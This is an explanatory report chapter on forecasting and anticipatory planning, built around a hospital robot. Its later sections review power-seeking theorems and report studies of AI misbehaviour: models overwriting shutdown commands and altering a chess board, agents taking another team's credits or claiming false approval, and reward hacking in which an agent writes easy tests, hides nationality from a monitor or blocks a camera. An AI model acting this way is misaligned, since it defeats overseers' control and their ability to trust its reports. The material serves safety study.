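Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the model to be exact. They want it to represent uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. The model can then allow a range of outcomes, and a proof that covers the whole range holds as long as the actual outcome falls within it. For example, the hospital's model can assume only that nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, without predicting where a porter will walk. If the scanner measures someone moving faster, an alarm can stop the robot.

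This caution limits how fast the robot can drive near people. At its full speed of 1 m/s, the robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, including its reaction time, and covers 0.7 m. A person can walk 2.4 m towards it in that time. To be sure of stopping half a metre short, the robot may drive at full speed only if nobody is within 3.6 m. At 0.3 m/s, the required distance falls to about 1.6 m. These limits would be acceptable in a basement service corridor, but at visiting time the robot would hardly move.

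So the critics are probably right about open settings, at least for now. For example, nobody has yet written down an equivalent of the 2 m/s limit for a software agent with internet access. The proposal looks most useful where a few simple limits cover everything that can go wrong, as they nearly do for collisions in a corridor.

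## Anticipating events and the behaviour of others

A hospital robot designed to assume that anyone nearby may walk towards it at 2 m/s hardly moves during busy visiting hours. Few people walk into robots, so a robot that can forecast who might do so can keep moving past everyone else. It then relies on forecasts of events it doesn't cause, such as a nurse stepping out of a door, and there is no longer a proof that it can always stop in time.

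### Whole trajectories or a single event

A trajectory forecast gives the path that a person or object will take, second by second. An event forecast gives one probability, that a particular thing will happen within a set time. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define it as

P(g = 1 at least once in the next L steps | current state and action)

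Here g is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. For the hospital robot, g could be 1 whenever someone is in the doorway ahead, and L could be five seconds. If nobody is there yet and the chance that someone steps out is 0.2% in each second, the probability that someone does so within five seconds is 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1%. Adding up the chance that the doorway is occupied in each second would give a different number, because a porter who stands there for three seconds would count three times. Chung and colleagues point out that such a sum can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability.

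Trajectories are more flexible. The robot can use a porter's predicted path to work out whether he will cross its own path, how close he will come and whether he will block the lift. But sampled trajectories give poor estimates of the probability of rare events. If the true chance is 1% and the robot samples 100 trajectories, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them contains the event, in which case the robot would estimate the risk as zero.

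An event forecaster gives the 1% directly and needs only a yes or no label for each recording, but each new event or time window usually needs its own labels and training. Whether someone steps out depends mostly on the staff, while whether the robot hits someone also depends on how the robot drives, so a forecaster trained on a cautious policy will underestimate collisions under a faster one. It therefore makes sense to use event forecasters for a few known hazards and predicted trajectories for general planning.

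### When a forecast justifies acting

Suppose the hospital counts everything in seconds of delay. Waiting at a door costs 20 seconds, a collision counts as 2,000, and waiting always prevents the collision. The robot should wait when the expected loss from going on is greater than the cost of waiting:

probability × loss avoided > cost of acting

So it waits whenever the probability is above 20 / 2,000, or 1%. If waiting prevented only half of the collisions, the loss avoided would be 1,000 seconds and the threshold would rise to 2%.

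The table gives the cost of four inaccurate forecasts.

| True chance of a collision | Forecast | Robot's choice | Average loss | Average loss with a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | Go on | 40 s | 20 s |
| 2% | 5% | Wait | 20 s | 20 s |
| 0.5% | 2% | Wait | 20 s | 10 s |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | Go on | 10 s | 10 s |

As at the half-open door, an error costs nothing unless it changes the robot's choice, so calibration matters most near the threshold.

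The rule also depends on a value judgement. By counting a collision as 2,000 seconds of waiting, the hospital accepts one collision to avoid 100 waits. Data can't show whether that trade-off is right, and the engineers who train the predictor shouldn't decide it.

The robot may also be able to slow down for 5 seconds, long enough to see whether anyone is coming, and then wait only if someone is. With a 2% risk, the average loss is 5 + 0.02 × 20 = 5.4 seconds, compared with 20 for waiting and 40 for going on. Looking first is the best of the three options for any risk between about 0.25% and 75%.

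### Forecasts that arrive in time

At full speed, the robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, so even a perfect forecast half a second ahead can't prevent a collision. Forecasts further ahead leave time to act but are usually less accurate. Suppose the robot passes 1,000 doors and would collide at 20 of them if it never waited.

| Forecast | Collisions forecast | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
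| None, robot always goes on | 0 | 0 | 40,000 s |
| None, robot always waits | 0 | 0 | 20,000 s |
| Half a second ahead | 19 | 10 | 40,200 s |
| Three seconds ahead | 14 | 100 | 14,280 s |
| Ten seconds ahead | 8 | 150 | 27,160 s |

The half-second forecaster is the most accurate, but its warnings come too late for the robot to stop, and using it is worse than having no forecaster. The ten-second forecaster leaves enough time to stop, but it misses so many collisions that the robot would do better to wait at every door. Engineers should therefore measure accuracy at the last moment when the robot can still respond, allowing for the time it takes to compute the forecast.

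Lead time is also a way to compare forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records) could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

### Predicting what other agents will do

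A porter's next step may depend on the robot's. If both move to the same side to let the other pass, they block each other again, so the robot needs to predict both their movements together. *Anticipation in robotics* (Winfield and Hafner, 2018) describes robots that predict their own behaviour as they interact with others, and reports that this can make the robots safer and produce simple "ethical" behaviours. The hospital robot could simulate each of its options, including the porter's likely response, and rule out any in which he steps back into a trolley.

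Other machines can be easier to predict than people, because engineers may be able to see what the machines are computing. Chung and colleagues tested how much this helps in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained four agents. MuZero and Thinker plan with a learned world model. DRC has no separate world model but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA doesn't plan. A separate network then predicted each agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right.

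The network predicted MuZero's behaviour correctly 40% of the time when given only the current position and move, and 87% of the time when it had access to MuZero's plan. If mistakes were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA were only moderately useful for predicting moves.

The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't improve these predictions at all, probably because the blue square had no effect on the reward and the agents ignored it. The oxygen tube on the floor could cause the same difficulty.

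Another way to predict an agent is to run a copy of it in a world model. With an accurate model, this predicted DRC and IMPALA even better than reading the plans predicted the other two agents. Chung and colleagues then made the world models worse in three ways: by shrinking them, by making a quarter of the agent's moves fail at random, and by hiding the agent's exact position. Predictions of moves generally lost less accuracy when they came from plans than when they came from simulations. A planner can act consistently on a flawed forecast, whereas a copy in a flawed simulation may meet situations it never saw in training and behave differently from the original. For predictions about the blue square, neither approach was consistently more robust.

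The agents were small and played a single puzzle game, so the figures won't carry over directly to hospital machines. But the result suggests that if the hospital also has a cleaning robot that plans, a simple measure would be for it to broadcast its plan. The delivery robot should still treat that plan as a forecast, because planners like MuZero search again at every step and may change the plan. Simulating the cleaning robot would be harder, since the world model would have to generate the camera images that the cleaning robot's policy takes as input.

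Chung and colleagues also warn that false alarms could lead people to shut down an agent that would not have done anything unsafe. The cost-loss rule applies here too. A small chance of harm can justify shutting down a cleaning robot, because this causes little disruption, but shutting down a machine that a patient depends on may need much stronger evidence.

### What past behaviour can't reveal

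Often an observer has only a record of what an agent did, not its plans or a copy of it. Bellot and colleagues, whose bounds concern this problem, give an example in which even a complete record isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. A medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how well each works for its current patients. Then it gets new patients, who all take another drug that improves their blood pressure to a level only 40% of the earlier patients had.

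The table gives the success rates implied by two world models the system might have. Both models fit everything the system has done and seen so far.

| Patients | Success with A | Success with B | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The record doesn't settle which treatment the system will choose, because it shows what happens at good blood pressure for only 40% of patients. With treatment B, all of these patients did well. The other 60% might all do badly once the new drug improves their blood pressure, so B's success rate could be as low as 40%. With treatment A, half of the 40% did well, which is 20% of all patients. If the other 60% all did well too, A's success rate would be 80%. Since A's highest possible success rate is above B's lowest, an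 observer can't rule out that the system will choose A. By the same reasoning, they can't rule out B.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out an action exactly when its best case is worse than another action's worst case. Suppose instead that 90% of the earlier patients had good blood pressure, and that among them B worked for 80% and A for 30%. B's success rate would then be at least 72% and A's at most 37%, so the observer could be sure the system wouldn't choose A. Prediction is therefore easier when the conditions of the new situation were already common in the old one.

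More recordings of the same patients wouldn't narrow these bounds, but knowing which variables influence which could. A hospital that has watched an AI system make a thousand good decisions on one ward may therefore still not know what it will do on another. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent and always picks the option that is best according to its own model. Bellot and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that the bounds are looser for less competent agents. The paper also proves that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an agent expects its decisions to be harmful or unfair.

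### Language models as forecasters of real events

Some events that matter to a hospital, such as a strike or a medicine shortage, depend on events outside it. The hospital's own recordings contain few examples of these, but language models can search the news and estimate how likely one is. The strongest evidence of how well the models do this comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that compares a team of its ten highest-ranked bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters, the Pros. Both teams answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers.

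*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

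The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, compared with nine of the ten in spring. In its analysis of the spring tournament, Metaculus notes that the Pros scored better on 64% of the 99 questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. It also cautions that 99 questions aren't enough to establish a tie.

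According to the Hindustan Times, bots took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, the first Cup an AI had won. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such placings as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

Evidence from a second test, ForecastBench, is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several language models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

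However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cited the Pros' large lead on Metaculus, but the 2026 tournaments have since weakened that argument.

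Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. Forecasters usually see the market's own probability for these questions, so they can do well just by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, calculates the score that copying alone would get.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
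| ForecastBench's own language models, without the market's probability | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the market's probability | 68.1 |
| Copying the market's probability | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024, with the market's probability | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the probability they had been given, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. The second row is worrying for a hospital, because no market sets a price on whether its laboratory will run out of sample tubes. The models in that row are simpler than the best systems, which also search the news, so a specialised forecaster could probably do better than those models did.

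An agent choosing what to do also needs to forecast what will happen if it takes a certain action, which these tests don't measure. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mix cause with coincidence, as the operators' records of the busy ward did. The institute is studying this in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

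The same article describes forecasts of AI progress as an anomaly, since the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast it would be. These forecasters may rely too much on past rates of change. If so, a hospital should be careful with forecasts about anything else that is changing unusually fast.

### Help that nobody asked for

A proactive assistant predicts what people will want and helps them before they ask. For example, the hospital robot might predict that a ward is about to run out of blankets. Bringing more saves a nurse 300 seconds if she wants them, but takes 60 seconds of her time if she doesn't. The robot can also ask first, which takes 10 seconds of her time. The table gives the average number of seconds saved.

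| Chance that the nurse wants blankets | Do nothing | Ask first | Bring them unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −4 | −53 |
| 50% | 0 | 140 | 120 |
| 90% | 0 | 260 | 264 |

Asking is best when the chance that help is wanted is between about 3% and 83%. If unwanted help wasted 600 seconds instead of 60, the robot would have to be more than 98% sure before acting without asking. A software assistant often needs to be similarly sure before it cancels an appointment or emails a patient without asking.

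Accuracy is a poor measure of such an assistant. Suppose it could help at 1,000 moments, and staff want help at 50 of them. The assistant acts 80 times, and its help is welcome 40 times. It makes the right choice 95% of the time, but so would an assistant that never acted. With the times given above, it saves staff 9,600 seconds overall. If each piece of unwanted help wasted 600 seconds, the same assistant would lose them 12,000 seconds overall. A useful test therefore has to report welcome help, unwanted help and missed needs separately, along with the benefit or harm of each.

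People may accept help they don't want, so measuring how often they accept it isn't enough either. A busy nurse may accept blankets from a robot because sending it away takes longer, and after enough unwanted deliveries she may start ignoring it. Testers could later ask staff whether they had wanted the help, and count how often they undid it.

### Rare events and changing habits

The more serious an accident is, the more data the robot needs before it can safely disregard the risk. With a threshold of 1%, the robot needs about 300 passes without an accident to be 95% sure that the risk is below the threshold. If an injury counts as 200,000 seconds instead of 2,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the robot needs about 30,000 such passes.

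When data on accidents is scarce, engineers can also train on near misses, which are more common but may have different causes. They can also repeat the rare recordings so that these have more influence on training. But repeating each one ten times turns a true chance of 2% into a forecast of about 17%. Engineers then have to divide the forecast odds by ten before applying the cost-loss rule, or the robot will wait far too often.

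People also adapt to the robot. When it is new, staff look before they step into the corridor. Once they learn that it usually stops for them, they may no longer look, and the chance of a collision might rise from 0.5% to 2%. A predictor trained in the first month would still forecast 0.5%, so the robot would keep going when it should wait. Adding years of old recordings would make this worse. Engineers can catch the change by comparing forecasts with data from only the last few weeks, although that leaves them with even fewer examples of rare events.

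### The risks of modelling people

A planner can use a model of how a person responds to the robot to find ways to influence that person. Suppose a nurse must check each sample's label before signing for it, and the robot gets a reward for quick handovers. Its world model predicts that she signs within ten seconds 60% of the time after a single chime, and 95% of the time if the robot keeps beeping while she is talking to a patient. A planner that only maximises reward will choose the beeping. The nurse now signs without checking the label, even though nobody told the robot to pressure her and its forecasts may be perfectly accurate.

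Adding a penalty for unchecked labels would fix only this case. A stronger safeguard is to limit how the robot can act towards people, for instance to one chime and one standard message that staff have approved. The planner then has very few ways to influence anyone. A language-model assistant is much harder to restrict because it can phrase a request in countless ways, some more persuasive than others.

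Data collected for forecasting can be used for surveillance even without a planner. To forecast when a particular nurse will pass a door, the robot has to keep a record of her movements. A manager could use the same record to time her breaks, and a thief could use it to find out when the medicine room is empty. The hospital can reduce this risk by forecasting events instead of individuals' movements. The chance that someone steps out of a door depends largely on the door and the time of day, so the robot can store counts for each door and delete people's trajectories after a few seconds.

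This protection withholds some personal information that would make the robot safer. For example, if it had information that a certain patient couldn't hear its chime, it could give him more room. The hospital could let such patients wear a tag that signals the robot to leave extra space, so the robot wouldn't need a record of who they are or where they have been.

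## Preparing for expected events and limiting what preparation may include

Once the hospital robot can forecast an urgent call, it can prepare before the call comes, for example by charging its battery, moving closer to the ward or planning a second route.

### Spending now to save later

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a ward will request an urgent delivery in the next hour. Charging the robot now takes 5 minutes, but if the request comes, an empty battery would delay the delivery by 60 minutes. Without charging, the average delay is 0.20 × 60 = 12 minutes, so charging saves 7 minutes on average. By the cost-loss rule, charging is worthwhile whenever the chance of a request is above 5/60, or about 8%. Four times out of five the robot will have charged unnecessarily, so engineers should judge a preparation by its average result and not by how often it was needed.

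The robot doesn't need a separate instruction to prepare. With the same predictor and the same reward, it charges if it plans an hour ahead. If it plans only five minutes ahead, it predicts a loss and no benefit from charging, because the call lies beyond its horizon. The world model also has to include the battery. Rovatsos points out that a simple route-planning search assumes that the vehicle never runs out of fuel. A program that used such a search would never plan a stop to refuel.

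An hour is 3,600 of the robot's one-second steps, far too many for a reliable rollout, so planners can learn to estimate what later tasks will cost. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) describes a robot that adds two costs when it plans: that of its current task, and the expected cost of one more task from the state in which it leaves the building. When the robot has no current task, only the second cost remains. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) defines the best-prepared state as the one that makes it as small as possible:

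s_prep = the state s with the lowest V(s)

V(s) is the expected cost of the robot's next task if it starts from state s. To find a state with a low V, the robot in *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024) repeatedly simulates moving an object and keeps the new arrangement if it lowers V. It also accepts some worse arrangements, less and less often as the search goes on, so that the search doesn't get stuck at the first decent one. Then it puts the room into the best arrangement it found. But V counts only the cost of the robot's own tasks, so the arrangement with the lowest V may get in everyone else's way.

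### Preparing for one event or for many

Suppose the 20% consists of an 8% chance of a call for blood, 7% for samples and 5% for medicine. None of these chances would justify charging by itself. Even for blood, the average saving is 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, less than the 5 that charging takes. But a full battery helps with all three, so together they easily justify charging. Loading a cool box helps only with blood. If loading takes 3 minutes and would save 15, the average saving is 0.08 × 15 = 1.2 minutes, so the robot shouldn't load it.

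An agent should sometimes prepare for the most likely event instead of keeping its options open. Suppose the lobby is 5 minutes from every collection point, and the collection points are 10 minutes from one another. If 40% of calls are for blood, a robot waiting at the blood bank needs 0.6 × 10 = 6 minutes on average to reach the right place, so the lobby is better. If 70% of calls are for blood, the average from the blood bank is 3 minutes, and the robot should wait there.

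A contingency plan sets out in advance what the agent will do in each case. Suppose cleaners sometimes close the robot's usual corridor. If the robot goes straight there and has to turn back, it loses 10 minutes. If it first passes a display that shows closures, it loses 1 minute, and switching routes there adds only 2 more. Passing the display saves time on average if the corridor is closed more than one time in eight (10p > 1 + 2p). It gives the robot an option, which is the chance to decide after learning more. The option would have no value if the robot already had reliable information about the corridor.

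### Preparation at other people's expense

The hospital has only one lift. If the robot holds it while waiting for a call, it saves 15 minutes when the call comes, or 3 minutes on average. Meanwhile, 20 people each wait 3 minutes longer.

| Preparation | Average saving | Cost to the robot | Net gain for the robot | Cost to other people | Net gain for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | 12 min | 5 min | 7 min | 0 min | 7 min |
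| Hold the lift | 3 min | 0 min | 3 min | 60 min | −57 min |

An objective that counts only the robot's own minutes favours both. The forecast may already be perfectly accurate, so a better predictor wouldn't help. Engineers could add a penalty for making other people wait, and a general penalty on side effects might catch some cases that nobody listed.

The lift is an example of a wider problem. A full battery, a free lift, a pass that opens every door and not being switched off would all help the robot deliver blood, samples or medicine, or do almost anything else the hospital might ask. Researchers call such things convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue them as a means. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney names Omohundro and Bostrom as the idea's most prominent advocates and notes that many of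 the proposed examples, including self-preservation, can be grouped under power-seeking. The worry is that a capable planner will seek resources, access and continued operation without being asked, just as the robot found a reason to charge.

### What the theorems on power prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this worry into mathematics. They define the power of a state as how much reward the agent could get from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions:

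POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if its reward function is R, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. A robot that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

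The main theorem is based on counting the ways rewards can be assigned to outcomes. Suppose the robot can either switch off for good or stay on and settle at the pharmacy, the laboratory or the ward, and these four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Switching off is best in only 6 of the 24 possible assignments, those that give it the 4. In the other 18, staying on is best. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another, then for any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

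The theorems assume a finite world that the agent observes completely and an agent that always acts optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that counts only the next step's reward has no such tendency. If every state's reward is drawn at random in the same way, a next state that leads to many others is no more likely to be best than a dead end.

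The theorems also don't prove that power-seeking harms anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say that this isn't yet formally understood. Keeping options open can also make an agent more careful. For example, most goals favour not breaking a vase, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. More power isn't always better for an agent's goal, either. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), constructs a case where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of random reward functions.

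### Do the theorems apply to trained systems?

Turner and colleagues accept that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that changing the agent's parameters, such as its goal, can redirect its choice from one outcome to another. Under most parameter settings, such an agent ends up in the larger set of outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that makes the same choice whatever its goal, which suggests that designers could aim for a robot that switches off on command no matter what else it is doing.

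A second objection is that the count above treats all 24 assignments of rewards as equally probable, but engineers don't assign rewards at random. A hospital, for example, would deliberately reward its robot for switching off when told to. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals that fit the rewards the agent received in training. They prove, also under simplifying assumptions, that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

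Philosophers also disagree about how widely the conclusion applies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Gallow's analysis found a bias towards choices that leave more options later, but no bias towards self-preservation, which he would give no better than even odds.

The theorems are good reason to expect that long-horizon planners will find resources useful. They don't give the probability that a particular trained system will take resources, so researchers have to measure it.

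### Unrequested steps by language-model agents

Some of the first reports involved games and shutdown commands. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes agents that played chess against a powerful program and occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. In another report, models were told to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

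A model told both to finish the problems and to shut down may have put the first instruction ahead of the second, so the shutdown result may have nothing to do with self-preservation. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a follow-up analysis that attributes much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

Their own test has clearer rules. Agents work at a computer terminal on seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each task has an approved route, such as asking for an extension, and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team, overriding maintenance controls or disabling a scheduled shutdown. Ten models did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

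The table gives the rates for six of the conditions, with 210 runs each. Some of these rates are derived from the differences the paper reports.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, approved route works | 1.9% |
| Same, but the task is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 8.1% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
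| Rules forbid the shortcut, approved route doesn't work | 17.6% |

Agents took the shortcut far more often when it was useful. When the rules permitted it, they took it in 17 runs where it helped and 1 where it didn't. Raising the stakes made no difference. The rules allowed the shortcut in 18 of the 86 cases, so the 5.1% is not a rate of disobedience. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

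An audit of the 86 cases confirmed that in 83 the agent took a shortcut to complete its task, and in 74 of these it had tried the approved route first. When the approved route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The shortcuts look more like giving too much weight to the current task than gathering resources for later ones. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against users' intentions, but the tasks were short and gave the agents little occasion for long-term preparation. The models may also have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. They clearly mentioned this in only 11 runs, but may have recognised it in others without mentioning it.

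Other tests score what models write instead of what they do. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown to 16 successive versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers had trained it partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The share of responses with power-seeking reasoning was 25.0% before preference training, reached 46.1% early in the reinforcement learning that followed, and fell to 11.8% by the end. If reinforcement learning of this kind steadily encouraged power-seeking, the share should have kept rising.

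So more reinforcement learning doesn't always mean more talk of power. But the two language models that judged the responses agreed only 69% of the time on average, and 55% at the peak. The test also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). If later versions reasoned at greater length, part of the fall could be because they reached the limit before answering.

### Budgets, permissions and approval

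Punishing unwanted preparation whenever someone notices it may not be enough. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that, because gaining power often produces useful results that earn rewards, such punishment could teach an agent to gain power discreetly or where nobody is monitoring. Limits that the agent can't change avoid this problem, at least for the resources they cover.

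A budget caps how much of something the agent can use. The hospital could let the robot hold the lift for at most 30 seconds per trip, but 200 trips a day could still add up to 100 minutes, so the hospital also needs a daily limit. The lift's own controller should enforce both limits, because a robot that plans how to achieve its objective may also find a way around a rule in its own software.

Permissions determine which actions are possible. For example, a door pass could work only for the current delivery. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found some evidence that an agent's behaviour depends both on reminders of the policy and on what its tools allow. In a follow-up where the approved routes were blocked, agents using the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4, as did an approved way to report that the task was blocked. Most of the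 remaining cases were in the budget task, where the agents could still use a tool for transferring credits. Removing that tool's access to other teams' credits would have prevented those transfers.

Limiting an agent's actions is difficult because real tasks allow many ways to reach the same result. An agent that can't delete a file might overwrite it instead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes such limits as sensible where people know which actions are risky, but hard to design for an agent with general access to a computer.

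Before taking an irreversible step, the agent can ask a person for approval. If each request takes 30 seconds of staff time, requests for every trip would take 100 minutes a day, while requests for only four irreversible steps would take 2 minutes. If nobody answers, the agent should not take the step. The approval record also shouldn't come from the agent. In one of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' runs, a model wrote that the finance department had approved an unauthorised transfer.

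Approving each step separately can still let through a harmful plan if every step looks harmless on its own. The robot may be allowed to park a trolley and call the lift, and then park the trolley in the lift's doorway to hold the door open for the robot's next trip.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Preparation can also be limited by shortening the agent's planning horizon. A robot that considers only the next few minutes has no reason to hold the lift for a later call, but it also has no reason to charge. A training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) tries to keep the useful preparation. The agent learns only from short-term rewards, which include approval from an overseer, either a person or another model, for actions likely to help later.

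Training goes through these steps:

1. The agent takes an action and receives any immediate reward.
2. The overseer judges how useful the action seems for the future, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The program adds this approval to the immediate reward.
4. It adjusts the policy to make actions with a high total more likely, and ignores all later rewards.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards also strengthen the actions that led to them. Suppose the robot discovers by accident that spending 1 minute moving a trolley into the lift doorway saves 3 minutes on its next trip. The staff who approve its actions understand why charging is useful, but see no use in leaving a trolley there.

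| Action | Immediate reward | Later reward | Total in ordinary training | Approval | Total in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −5 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Leave a trolley in the doorway | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Ordinary training teaches the robot both actions, while MONA teaches it only to charge. The staff only have to avoid approving actions whose usefulness they don't understand. They don't have to detect the trick or even think of it.

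Farquhar and colleagues call tricks like the trolley one multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. They compared MONA with ordinary training on three examples. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

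In the second, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. The monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model made decisions that didn't depend on nationality. (The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. When the team accidentally reversed its penalty, the ordinary model still hid the information.)

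The third was a grid world in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. It can get more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the published data for agents with neural-network policies. The ordinary agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent exploited the camera 0.0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

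### The cost and limits of MONA

The overseer's foresight limits what a MONA agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players until it proved brilliant. An overseer who saw no point in such a move wouldn't have approved it. The paper proves that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is perfect, and does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly reflects how the expert would continue. If the approval is poor, the agent may not learn the task at all.

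In the grid world, a longer horizon made up for noisy approval, but the agent learned to block the camera once the horizon passed a certain length. Designers can therefore choose a horizon between a single step and the whole task, but they have to find the right length by experiment.

Approval by people is slow and expensive, so developers will want to automate it. One way is to have a fixed copy of the agent finish the task and use the result as the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans, the model again learned to pass along nationality. Approval has to depend on whether an action looks like a good idea, because approval based on results rewards any trick that produces them.

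Heath instead trained classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended or exploitative behaviour, and used the difference as approval. The best version never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so the low figure may be due to too little training rather than a flaw in learned approval.

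MONA doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming example, the model could still write code that hard-coded the answers its tests checked for. The agent can also gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues stress that MONA doesn't guarantee protection against longer tricks either, since an agent may take the first step for some other reason and then need only one more to complete the trick.

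The method also limits only what training rewards. A robot that searches through long rollouts before acting could still find the trolley trick after training, so its search would need a limit too.

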